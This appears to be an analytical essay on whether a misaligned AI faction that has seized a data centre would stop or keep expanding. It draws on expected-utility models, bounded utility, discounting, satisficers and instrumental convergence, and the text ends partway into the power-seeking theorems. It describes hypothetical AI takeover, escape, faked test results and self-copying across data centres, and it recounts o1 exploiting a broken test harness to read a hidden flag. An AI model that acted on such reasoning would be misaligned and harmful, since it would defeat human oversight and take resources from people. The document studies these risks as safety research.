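# Would a Misaligned AI Stop After an Initial Attack or Keep Expanding?

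## What it means for an AI attack to stop or to spread

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Researchers have long debated whether a capable misaligned system would ever turn against people. A further question is whether a system that had already successfully attacked people, or taken something from them against their will, would stop there or keep going.

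*Cortes AI risk and the dynamics of competing conquerors*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, describes a case in which several groups of AI systems are growing stronger and one of them seizes a data centre, a building full of the computers on which such systems run. Data centres are valuable and lightly defended, so the seizure may be relatively easy, but it also starts a war with humans, perhaps before the group is strong enough to win. The group can then wait and hope, offer terms, copy itself into other data centres, or attack whoever is about to cut the power. The case is hypothetical, although AI agents did break into outside organisations' computers in 2026.

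An AI faction is one AI system, or several acting together, that pursues its own ends against people or other AI systems. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein allows the AI side of a war to be a single agent far more capable than any human, a swarm of identical weaker agents, or a union of dissimilar AIs that have agreed to cooperate. He expects the structure of the game to matter more than the structure of the players. That simplification is usually harmless, but it can hide differences between a faction's members. Joe Carlsmith points out in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that even copies of the same model might each want power for themselves. A faction like that could not simply decide to stop, because some members might halt while others carried on.

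### Expansion and escalation

A faction's initial attack is its first openly hostile or unauthorised act, in this case the seizure of the data centre. Expansion means taking further targets, resources or control after that. Escalation means an increase in the force used or in the stakes, by either side. Expansion and escalation often happen together, but either can happen alone. A faction that quietly rents more computers with stolen payment details is expanding without escalating, at least until somebody notices. If it stays in its one building but replaces the locked doors with armed drones, it is only escalating. The people outside also escalate if they bomb a building that they had only surrounded.

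*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 monograph by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, defines escalation more broadly, as any increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Opening a new front therefore counts as "horizontal" escalation. It is more convenient here to keep expansion separate, but the idea of thresholds is still useful because they depend on how participants see the conflict rather than on the amount of damage. The first great firebombing raid on Tokyo in 1945 killed more people than the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, yet leaders on both sides saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase. American submarines went from sinking very few Japanese merchant ships to wrecking Japan's economy without any single step changing the terms of the war.

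Participants also misjudge each other's thresholds for escalation. In 1995 NATO planners chose cruise missiles for a target in Bosnia for purely practical reasons, but Serbian leaders saw the choice as a major escalation. An AI faction and its opponents could easily misjudge each other in the same way, since they would have no past war with each other to learn from. The faction might regard acquiring a second data centre as routine, while its opponents saw it as an escalation.

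### Four ways of stopping

A faction stops when it could try to take more and does not. If people storm the building and switch off the machines, they have defeated the faction, but it has not stopped in this sense, because its goals are unchanged and a copy restored from a backup would presumably carry on.

A faction that could continue might stop because it is satisfied and places no value on gaining more. It might be deterred, meaning that it wants more but would lose too much by continuing. It might be settled, meaning that it prefers an agreement with people to further conflict. Or it might be restrained because its own values forbid further harm.

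A faction that has stopped attacking looks the same from outside whether it is deterred, settled, satisfied or restrained, but different things would lead it to attack again. A deterred faction resumes when the other side's guard drops or its own strength grows, so a faction that is merely biding its time counts as deterred. A settled faction resumes when it no longer trusts the other side to keep the deal. A satisfied faction resumes when something threatens what it already has, and a restrained one resumes when it finds a course of action that its values permit. A government that saw the fighting die down without knowing which kind of faction it faced would have little idea how long the pause would last.

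### The argument for continued expansion

The case for expecting a faction to go on rests on four premises:

1. More resources or more control would still serve the AI's goals.
2. Going on is worth its cost and risk, compared with halting.
3. No settlement exists that the AI prefers and can trust.
4. Nothing in the AI's values rules out further harm.

If all four conditions hold and the AI acts on its reasons, it continues. If the first condition fails, the AI is satisfied; if the second fails, it is deterred; if the third fails, it is settled; and if the fourth fails, it is restrained.

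The proviso that the AI acts on its reasons rules out some AIs. Carlsmith lists conditions that an AI must meet before the idea of strategic power-seeking applies to it. Among other things, it must make plans and stick to them, and it must care about outcomes far enough ahead to use the power it gains. An AI that has ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help. An AI that got into a data centre by accident during a short task might likewise stop when the task ended.

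An AI could seek more resources or control as a final goal, which it wants for its own sake, or as an instrumental goal, which it wants because it helps to reach something else. "Wants" need not imply feelings. *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) defines a goal as a fairly simple description from which one can work out how the agent is likely to behave, and that definition is enough for the argument. Hardly any AI would want data centres for their own sake, but an AI whose final goal is to prove theorems or get high marks from an automatic grader can use computers to reach that goal, and can also use protection from people who might turn it off.

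Barnett and Gillen think that this instrumental pull would put a misaligned AI in direct competition with humans, who also want resources and can fight back. They consider the objection that the AI's goals might be modest, so that it solves its one problem and then wants nothing more. They answer that developers have too little control over what goals an AI picks up in training, and that a goal with many parts will probably include at least one ambitious part. How far that answer holds depends on which goals are satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources can fulfil them.

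Even a modest AI might not stop, though. *Can the AI be satisfied*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a fully satisfied AI could still see people as a source of threats, since they might build a rival. This is why the first premise has to mention control as well as resources. A faction with all the computers it can use may still have reason to make sure nobody can switch them off.

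**Cost and risk.** The usual way to compare risky options is by expected utility. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, and an agent that maximises expected utility takes the option with the highest total. Let 1 stand for winning everything in dispute and 0 for shutdown. Goldstein uses the example of a side with a 50% chance of winning a war that destroys 20% of the prize. Suppose, to complete the comparison, that halting gives the faction an even chance of keeping a position worth 0.6:

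Going on: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.40  
Halting: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.30

This faction goes on. If its chance of winning falls to 30%, going on is worth only 0.24, so it halts. If its chance of winning stays at 50% but the position it already holds is worth 0.9 to it, halting is worth 0.45, so it also halts. The value of halting matters as much as the value of going on, because halting is risky too, since people may retake the building.

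Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* works through an extreme case for an AI that is still under its developers' control and wants only things that are cheap to provide. If the developers already give it 99% of what it could hope for, it gains from attempting a takeover only when its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that they will keep providing. At 90% confidence, that threshold is about 89%, which suggests that an AI with small wants could be quite easy to keep peaceful. After an initial attack, the threshold is probably lower, because the faction has much less reason to believe that the people it has just robbed will keep supplying it.

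People can try to change the AI's calculation through deterrence. *Dangerous Thresholds* distinguishes threats of punishment from denial, which means convincing the opponent that its next move will fail, and finds punishment less reliable when the opponent has more at stake. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) doubts that deterrence makes sense at all against a highly capable AI outside human control, because sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect once the AI can copy itself and secure its own computers and energy. This is a serious objection to punishment but a weaker one to denial, which depends only on the AI's estimate of its chances. The objection also concerns an AI that can already copy itself at will and maintain its own power supply, which is much stronger than a faction confined to one building.

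War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is usually some way to divide it that both would prefer to fighting. Political scientists call the model that starts from this idea the bargaining model of war. The third premise therefore depends mainly on trust, because there may be a settlement that the faction would gladly accept if it could count on people to keep it.

**Values that forbid harm.** *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an aligned AI as one whose goals include the good of humans, so that seizing control carries an enormous or even infinite cost. Its misaligned AI counts only practical costs, such as resources lost in the struggle. Real cases could well fall in between. A mild aversion to harming people counts as another cost under the second premise, and a large enough gain outweighs it.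 The fourth premise fails only if one of the AI's values prohibits harm absolutely.

The initial attack is evidence about which prohibitions the AI has. An AI that has seized a building by force evidently has no absolute prohibition on theft, though it may still have one on killing. It is unclear how reassuring that is, because a prohibition rules out only what it actually describes. Barnett and Gillen imagine an AI whose designers wanted it to have little effect outside its laboratory. The AI instead learns to let no physical substance from the laboratory affect the outside world, so it sends radio signals to computers elsewhere.

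### The range of power

How much each premise matters depends on how strong the faction is. Goldstein sets aside both AIs that people can shut down easily and AIs that nobody can resist. A weak AI may be misaligned and may even attack, but people defeat it before the question of stopping comes up. He compares the strongest AIs to humans who step on anthills. As the gap in power widens, the stronger side's losses from the conflict shrink towards nothing, and models of strategy no longer explain much.

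Carlsmith argues that an AI's choice to seek power depends on how content it is with its best peaceful option, how much it values the power it would gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how much it dislikes trying and failing. The choice is simpler for an AI that can take over the world easily and by many different routes, because it has little reason to worry about failure and can probably find a route that its scruples allow. It then only has to prefer having taken over, even slightly, to its best alternative. The second premise is therefore almost certain to hold, and the AI has little need for a settlement.

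Saklakov's model belongs at this end of the range. In the model, a far-sighted AI that faces even a 1% risk of shutdown at each step has a strong incentive to seize control. But the model assumes that an AI always succeeds when it confronts humans, and the faction in the data centre might fail.

In the middle of the range, every factor still matters. The faction may lose a fight or be damaged by one, and people are strong enough to have something to offer it. Each side also has more reason to fear waiting than it would at either end of the range. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that people could stop a hostile AI only before it became superintelligent. People would therefore worry that the AI was about to gain the upper hand, and the AI would expect them to try to shut it down. The result would be a security dilemma, in which the steps each side takes to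 protect itself make the other less safe.

A faction may also spread beyond where it began. In one of Barnett and Gillen's stories, an AI gains control of the data centre where it is being trained, fakes its test results, finds a way out and copies itself to data centres around the world. They say such stories are too specific to be accurate, but it is plausible that each gain improves the odds of the next. An open seizure also reduces those odds by alerting people who can still respond. Which effect is larger will vary from case to case.

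Neither side would know exactly where in the range the faction stood. Goldstein observes that there is no obvious way to turn an AI's test score into its chance of winning a war. The faction in the data centre and the people outside would have to choose their next moves based on different guesses about the faction's strength.

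## Goals that can be satisfied and goals that cannot

A faction that holds one data centre, however strong it is, has a reason to take another only if doing so would advance its goals. How much it would advance them depends on the value of one more unit of resources, such as a computer, a dollar or a kilowatt-hour, to an AI that already has plenty. A goal is satiable if that value falls almost to zero once the AI has some limited amount, and insatiable if further units always serve the goal appreciably better.

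Most people have some goals that can be satisfied and some that cannot. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, use the desire for oxygen as an example of the first kind. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone keeps a growing stockpile of oxygen canisters. The desire for wealth is harder to satisfy, since most people who saw an easy way to become vastly richer would probably take it.

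### Two utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much an agent values it. Let R stand for the resources that an AI holds. The simplest function for an insatiable goal is linear:

U(R) = R

The thousandth data centre is then worth exactly as much as the first. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would have a function like this if every unit of resources made the same number of paperclips. An AI with a satiable goal might have a bounded function instead:

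U(R) = 1 − e^(−R/k)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718, and k is an amount of resources that sets how slowly the AI's utility levels off. Utility starts at 0 and rises towards 1 but never reaches it. When the AI holds R, a small extra unit adds e^(−R/k)/k, which falls by 63% each time the AI's holdings grow by k. An AI that holds k has 63% of the maximum utility, and one that holds 5k has 99.3%.

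Suppose that the AI's holdings are safe if it stops, and that it loses everything if it keeps expanding and fails. For an AI with the bounded function and holdings of 5k, even unlimited resources would add only the last 0.7% of its possible utility, so it stops if expanding carries more than about a 0.7% risk of ruin. An AI with the linear function that could multiply its holdings by 100 chooses between a certain R and a chance of 100R, so it keeps expanding whenever its chance of success exceeds 1%.

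The bounded AI is only this cautious because it is already rich by its own standards. The same hundredfold prize looks very different to an AI with the same function that has just begun:

| Holdings | Share of maximum utility | Chance of success needed, bounded AI | Chance of success needed, linear AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01k | 1% | 1.6% | 1% |
| 0.1k | 9.5% | 9.5% | 1% |
| k | 63% | 63% | 1% |
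| 5k | 99.3% | 99.3% | 1% |

A bounded AI that has only a hundredth of k takes nearly the same gambles as the linear one. A satiable goal can still be enormous. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI might need a whole solar system or galaxy before it was satisfied. A faction with that goal and one data centre would in practice behave as if its goal were insatiable. Knowing that a goal has a limit is therefore not very reassuring without some idea of how high the limit is.

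Diminishing returns are not enough to make an AI cautious either. If utility is the square root of resources, a hundredfold gain still multiplies utility by ten, so the AI keeps expanding if its chance of success exceeds 10%. For a ten-thousandfold gain, the threshold falls to 1%. If an AI's utility has no upper limit, some possible gain is always large enough to justify the risk, however small the chance of success. Partly for this reason, Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose training AI systems towards the bounded function.

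The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that failure loses everything. With the bounded function above, the chance of success that an AI requires depends on how much it would lose by failing, whatever else it owns. Suppose an AI with 5k tries to rent more computers under a false name. If failure would lose it only 0.01k and success would give it all it could use, it needs only a 1% chance of success. Such an AI would avoid open war but might continue to expand through deniable steps that risk little. It would not try very hard, though, because even a slight dislike of the effort would outweigh the little it has left to gain.

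### One insatiable preference among many

An AI shaped by training would probably have many preferences rather than one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this makes satisfaction less likely, because a single insatiable preference makes the whole set insatiable. An AI might fulfil nearly all its strange aims with the output of one nuclear power plant and still want the rest of the universe for the last one.

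One can test this by adding a very weak linear preference to the bounded function:

U(R) = 1 − e^(−R/k) + 0.0001 × R/k

At holdings of 5k, the linear part contributes only 0.0005 to a total of about 0.994. If the AI could multiply its holdings by 100, it would need about a 95% chance of success to take the risk, so it is nearly as cautious as before. If it could multiply them by a billion, a chance of two in a million would be enough, because the linear part would account for almost all of the possible gain.

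The result depends on the weak preference being linear. Suppose instead that the AI always likes having more, but that all the resources in the universe could add only 0.001 to its utility through this preference. Its remaining gain at 5k is still less than 1%, so no further expansion could justify a 1% risk of ruin. The AI would use the rest of the universe if it could do so without risk, but it would not fight a dangerous war for it.

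Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with superintelligent AIs, which might risk so little by expanding that even the slightest preference for more would be enough to keep them going. A faction that could lose would need a strong preference for more, and nobody knows how strong a trained AI's remaining unsatisfied preferences would be.

Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect at least one preference with a very wide reach. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he argues that a utility function is simpler if it covers everything the AI knows about than if it has an extra mechanism limiting it in space, time and effort. If training produces a function with a hundred uncontrolled pieces, he thinks at least one of them could probably always do a little better with a little more energy. This is plausible, but doing "a little better" is compatible with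 a bounded function. The AI would still have a use for more resources, but the argument doesn't establish how much risk it would take to get them.

### Certainty and permanent defence

An AI might never stop working on a goal, even one with a definite end point. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that only wants a particular car to be red. Once it has painted the car, it can still spend energy on making extra sure it is red. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same point with an AI that has to produce a fixed number of paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it always has some reason to check again.

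But an AI that is almost certain it has met its goal has little to gain from further checks. Suppose that Bostrom's AI is 99.9% sure that it has met its quota, and that seizing another data centre to run more checks would raise this to 99.99%. If the seizure carried a 1% risk that people would destroy the AI and its paperclips, its expected utility would fall from 0.999 to about 0.990. The AI would do better to recount the paperclips with the computers it has. The argument for expansion is stronger when the goal is hard to verify, because an AI that is only 60% sure it has succeeded could still raise its expected utility by up to 0.4.

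The red car also needs protection, since somebody might paint it blue. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that wanted to defend even one thing until the end of time would want to gather matter and build defences against aliens who might arrive millions of years from now. This argument is better than the one about certainty because it challenges the assumption that the AI's holdings are safe if it stops expanding. A tin of paint is enough to make a car red, but there is no obvious limit to how well the AI could guard it, so protecting a result can take far more resources than achieving it.

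If an AI with 5k thinks it has a 10% chance of losing everything by halting, halting is worth only 0.9 × 0.993, or about 0.89. It then keeps expanding if doing so gives it a better than 89% chance of reaching complete safety. A new faction would face threats from people much sooner than from aliens. The AI should keep expanding only if that makes it safer overall, and attacking a second target could easily create more danger than it removes.

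Thornley and MacAskill describe another way an AI with modest wants could be hard to satisfy. Its utility function has an upper bound but no lower bound, and utility falls very steeply for any outcomes the AI regards as worse than having nothing. One of their imaginary AIs, which likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones, gives up a near-certainty of arbitrarily many blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. They acknowledge that an AI with this attitude to human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of something worse. An AI could therefore do a great deal to prevent outcomes it dislikes, even if it needs hardly any resources to get what it wants.

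### Satisficers

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any outcome that is good enough rather than looking for the best one. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 LessWrong post, gives the example of an AI that values each paperclip equally and aims for an expected total of nine. It meets this target once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. It then has no need to make more or keep recounting them. A faction of satisficers that already had enough could stop even if it could improve its position at no risk.

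Armstrong nevertheless thinks, as his title indicates, that a satisficer would tend to turn into a maximiser, an agent that always looks for the best outcome. Yudkowsky explains that building a maximiser is itself a way of getting a good enough result. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, he and Soares compare the satisficer to a very lazy person who gets the chance to create a much harder-working servant. Creating the servant may be the laziest thing the person can do. An AI could also rewrite itself, and they argue in *Can we just make it lazy?* that it would not mind curing its own laziness if that took little enough effort.

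The argument shows that a satisficer would accept building a maximiser, but not that it would prefer to. If its position is already good enough, doing nothing also meets its standard and takes less effort. Building a maximiser is also risky, because the new AI might not share its builder's goals. A satisficer with a demanding standard would take that risk into account, but one with an undemanding standard might not, so the AI that is easiest to satisfy could be the most careless about what it builds. It might also have to make thousands of decisions about which programs to write and which tasks to delegate, and a single one could be enough to produce a maximiser.

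A faction that has not yet reached its standard cannot accept doing nothing, and a hard-working helper may be the easiest way to reach it. The instability of satisficers is therefore more worrying just after an initial attack, when the faction's hold on its building is weak, than after the faction has become secure.

An AI that maximises a bounded function avoids this problem. It ranks all its options, so with holdings of 5k it rejects any plan that carries more than a 0.7% risk of ruin, including a plan to build a reckless successor. Thornley and MacAskill argue that such an AI would also have no reason to abandon its caution on reflection. Its preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, so nobody can lead it through a series of trades that it accepts one by one but that leaves it worse off overall. It also wouldn't change its mind if it faced the same gamble many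 times, or if many copies of it faced the gamble at once. If it turns down each of a set of independent gambles, it also turns down the whole set, so a faction of identical copies would not agree to take a set of independent risks together that each copy would refuse alone.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training could produce a stable limit on effort. They expect any laziness that developers trained into an AI to be a "surface patch" that would not last as the AI became more capable. In their view, pushing the world in some direction is a simpler plan than pushing it a little, but not too much, and not building anything else that pushes harder. Thornley and MacAskill reply, in effect, that the bounded function is only slightly more complicated than the linear one, although they admit that it is hard to predict whether training would favour one kind of AI or the other. Yudkowsky and Soares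 are also discussing a limit on effort, which may need many additional rules. Thornley and MacAskill are discussing a limit on how much an outcome can be worth, which is a single feature of the goal and does not restrict how efficiently the AI pursues it.

### Short time horizons

An AI may also lack a reason to expand because it cares too little about the future. A discount factor is a common way to represent this. It is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each time step of delay. With a yearly factor of 0.79, a reward loses about half its value for every three years of delay.

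Suppose that an AI with the linear function has this discount factor, and that expanding would tie up all its resources for 12 years and then leave it with 100 times as much. Discounting over 12 years reduces the value of those resources from 100 to about 6, so the AI would need a 17% chance of success to attempt the expansion, instead of the 1% it would need without discounting. If the expansion took 20 years, the AI would not attempt it even if success were certain. A short time horizon can therefore make an AI with an insatiable goal behave like one whose goal is easily satisfied.

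An AI's impatience gives less protection the faster it can act. Carlsmith notes that how far ahead an AI must care about for power-seeking to be worthwhile depends on how long it takes to gain power and then use it. A faction that could copy itself into 100 data centres within a week would lose almost nothing by waiting that long, even if it discounted the future heavily.

Discounting is particularly effective against the argument from permanent defence. A forum comment, *We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs*, suggests giving an AI the goal of keeping a cube of tungsten on the desk of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, with a discount of 21% a year. About half of the total possible value then comes from the first three years. Suppose the chance of somebody permanently removing the cube is 1 in 100,000 each year. An AI that cared equally about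 each of the next million years would expect to lose nearly all the value, because the cube would almost certainly disappear early in that period. With the proposed discount, the risk reduces the total expected value by only about 0.004%, so the AI would have hardly any reason to defend the cube.

Carlsmith sees no strong commercial argument for building AIs whose goals extend indefinitely into the future, and he thinks many of the tasks people want done are too short to encourage large-scale power-seeking. But some tasks require planning years ahead, such as helping a company grow over five years or managing someone's retirement savings. An AI might also acquire a longer time horizon than its developers intended, for example by interpreting an instruction to be harmless as a duty to minimise harm in the distant future too.

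### Whether developers select for ambition

Yudkowsky expects AIs to be ambitious for a reason that does not depend on the details of utility functions. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and never bothered anyone, he says, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Companies earn more from AIs that work hard at difficult problems, so they will replace those with modest goals. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, he and Soares add that developers have already retrained slightly lazy AIs to push harder.

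The argument concerns the whole series of AIs that companies build, and it gives a reason to think that somebody will eventually build an ambitious one, even if most of the earlier ones were easily satisfied. It doesn't show that any particular faction would keep going after its initial attack. The attack is probably better evidence of that, since the AI with the solar panel would never have seized a data centre. But this evidence is limited too, because an AI with a bounded goal takes large risks while it has almost nothing and stops once it has enough. Its first attack is therefore stronger evidence of how little it had than of how much it ultimately wants.

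Yudkowsky's example of what companies train AIs to do is a security exercise that OpenAI gave to an early version of its o1 model in 2024. The model had to break into a program on another machine and read a hidden piece of text, but the program had not started because of a fault in the test. The model searched the network and found that a mistake in the setup let it control the system that ran the test programs. It failed to repair the broken program, then started a new copy with a command that printed the hidden text. Yudkowsky attributes this persistence to training that rewarded correct answers to difficult questions and so taught the model to notice its errors, backtrack and try other approaches.

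The episode shows that a model may look for unexpected routes when the obvious one is blocked, but it is much weaker evidence about how far the model's goals extend. OpenAI's description, as Yudkowsky quotes it, ends with o1 reading the flag and mentions no attempt to use its new access for anything else. Yudkowsky's comparison with the chess program Stockfish has the same limitation, because an agent can pursue a small goal relentlessly. Stockfish contests every pawn as a result of its general search for winning positions, yet it has no aims outside the game.

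Persistence and ambition could still be connected in practice. Developers want AIs to take on larger problems, such as curing cancer, and an AI that pursued such a problem persistently could use a great many computers. Training on long projects might also lengthen the time horizon of an AI's goals. Yudkowsky adds that people who have never acted on large ambitions may still have them, since nobody has ever offered them the universe. The same caution applies to o1, which had access only to a small test network and so had no chance to act on large ambitions.

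### AI systems with limited wants

Researchers have recently begun to ask whether developers could deliberately make an AI's wants easier to satisfy. Redwood Research proposes giving AIs some of the things that developers did not intend them to want, provided that these are easy to provide and the AI has not been caught doing anything dangerous. Redwood's main example is an AI that largely wants to help but also has a drive to get high scores, which makes its work careless. High scores are easy to give, so refusing them would create needless conflict. The proposal works only if the drive for high scores stays small, and Redwood warns against satisfying a preference if doing so might make the AI more ambitious.

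Thornley and MacAskill want developers to go further and shape what the AI wants. Their main example uses the bounded function with k equal to $100. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of rebelling successfully and believes there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. If its utility were linear, people would have to promise it about 98% of the universe, because 0.51 × 0.98 is roughly 0.5. With the bounded function, about $394 is enough. Even an AI with k equal to $1 million would accept about $3.94 million.

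An AI with such small wants would also have little reason to continue after an attack. If it gained a data centre worth $100 million and could safely keep it, it would already have far more than it could use. However, Thornley and MacAskill warn that making an AI too averse to risk could encourage petty crime. It might prefer stealing $10 with a 99% chance of success to cooperating for a 51% chance of $394. In this report's terms, such an AI would be quite likely to make a small initial attack but very unlikely to expand.

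It is not yet clear how reliably developers could train such preferences. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models to behave as if such a description were always in their instructions. In one test question, the model could choose an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, with a loss of $70,000 if the gamble failed. A risk-neutral AI should choose the larger prize, but the researchers wanted the model to choose the smaller, likelier one.

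Two of Google's Gemma models learned the character almost as well as when the description was in their prompt, while two of Alibaba's Qwen models learned less of it. But when Dhoot and colleagues changed the form of the questions, the best Qwen versions made the desired choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for versions trained directly on example gambles. On the Gemma models, training on examples worked at least as well. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. The researchers had not intended this and treat it as a possible problem, although such a preference would probably make an AI less likely to expand.

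These models were fairly small, and the money was imaginary. In earlier experiments, Kristina Zhang, Thornley and colleagues found that caution learned from small gambles carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to gambles with astronomically large prizes. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that a hypothetical gamble is still very different from a real opportunity to take over the world, which developers cannot safely use for training. In a forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one of them wrote that he was unsure whether developers could make superintelligent AIs reliably risk-averse, and that he thought they had a somewhat better chance with less capable systems.

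Without special training, though, newer models seem to be becoming less risk-averse. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered a series of OpenAI models a choice between a sure number of tokens in a game and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.6 tokens, well below its average payout of 10. GPT-5.1 valued it at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. The researchers think newer models increasingly just calculate the average payout and choose the larger number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, however, remained more risk-averse, and Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose.

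A model that treats 20 tokens as twice as good as 10 behaves as if its utility were linear. But it has no use for game tokens, so its choices may reflect how it does arithmetic more than its preferences. Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to separate a model's attitude to risk from the value it places on additional units, and they tested only even odds. They also caution that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model would do when it could take real risks. Their results give some reason to doubt that AIs will be cautious by default, but we cannot use them to estimate a faction's k or to determine whether it would have one at all.

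## Why resources and control serve many goals, and the limits of that argument

We may be able to predict some of what a faction will do without knowing what its AIs ultimately want. In *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that almost all drivers need to stop for fuel, whatever their destination. For an AI, the equivalents of fuel might include computers, energy and protection from shutdown.

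Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" because he expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them. Bostrom generalized this idea in 2012 into a thesis that philosophers now call instrumental convergence. It holds that things such as survival, technology and resources would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. If that is right, more resources or control would serve the goals of most AIs, at least until they had as much as those goals could use.

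### Resources and control

Bostrom argues that people could be both potential threats and physical resources to an AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi. These are separate reasons for harming people, although writers often treat them as one. Omohundro also lists self-protection and acquiring resources as two different drives.

An AI can have a reason to acquire resources without having a reason to seek control, or the reverse. Suppose an AI's only goal is to finish a huge calculation by midnight. It has a reason to acquire as many computers as it can, but if nobody is likely to notice it before midnight, it has no use for control over anyone. Another AI's only goal might be to keep one small program running for a thousand years. Having more than one computer would help it very little, but it has a strong reason to make sure that nobody can cut the power.

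The two AIs would also choose different targets. The first would go wherever there are spare computers and might be willing to rent them. The second would focus on whoever could interfere with it, such as the company that supplies its electricity. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to want both resources and control, because not sharing the universe would leave it more resources for its open-ended preferences, and its plans would be more reliable if other agents made few of the relevant decisions. But the two aims can conflict for a weaker AI, because seizing a second data centre adds computers but also makes more enemies.

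### An agent that strips the regions it does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument about resources into a mathematical model. It works as follows:

1. The world consists of separate regions, each of which is in some state.
2. The agent has a pool of resources. At each time step it divides them among the regions and chooses an action in each one. An action may require resources, use them up or produce new ones. The agent can always do nothing, which requires no resources.
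3. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region, and its total utility is the sum: U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).
4. The agent follows whichever possible plan gives the highest total.

An agent is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same utility to all the region's possible states. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask what the agent would do to such a region if people lived there. They call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if the plan returns all the resources it borrows and at some point produces extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them.

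Their first theorem is that if the agent is indifferent to a region, and a "cheap lunch" there does not interfere with one of its best overall plans, then at least one best plan takes resources from the region. This is because the agent loses nothing in the long run by taking the lunch and does not mind what happens to the region. The second theorem is that if the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes resources from the region.

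The third theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region. Suppose the agent can achieve a utility of 100 in the rest of the world without the region's resources and 130 with them. If the difference between the best and worst states of the region is worth 20 to the agent, every best plan still involves taking resources, because 130 is more than 100 + 20. If the difference is worth 40, the theorem does not determine what the agent will do.

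These theorems show only that the agent takes something. To show how far it might go, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy world made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or permanently disordered. The agent can burn an ordered bit to gain a unit of energy, and it can spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible but gives some regions more weight than others. If it gives the human region no weight, and there are enough 0s elsewhere to change, it burns every bit in the region or all but one. If it gives the region some weight, it still changes the region, turning bits there into 1s and burning others until at most a single 0 is left.

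Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that anyone who expects a powerful, indifferent AI to leave people alone must show that the Earth's resources would not be worth the effort of taking them. Space has far more energy, but the AI could take both. They estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, or nearly 3 kilowatt-hours, which makes it hard to argue that the Earth would not be worth the effort.

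This is a good argument about an AI that nobody can resist, but the model leaves out much of what would matter to a faction that could lose. In the model, resources that the agent does not commit to a region stay safely in its pool, so nobody can raid them. Regions affect one another only through that pool, so an attack on one data centre cannot alarm the guards at the next. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can include other agents only if the AI has some way to predict the outcomes of its actions around them. If seizing a building might provoke an air strike on everything the faction owns, the faction cannot count on a net gain in resources.

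### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues took a different approach in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Their agent moves between a finite number of states, as in a simple video game, and receives a reward that depends on the state it is in. It always chooses the moves that earn the most reward over time, after discounting. They define the power of a state s as:

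Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor, V(s) is the most reward the agent can earn starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The average is over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by their probabilities. Roughly, a state has more power if an agent with unknown goals could expect to do better from there. The formula subtracts R(s) because power concerns what the agent can do next, and the fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

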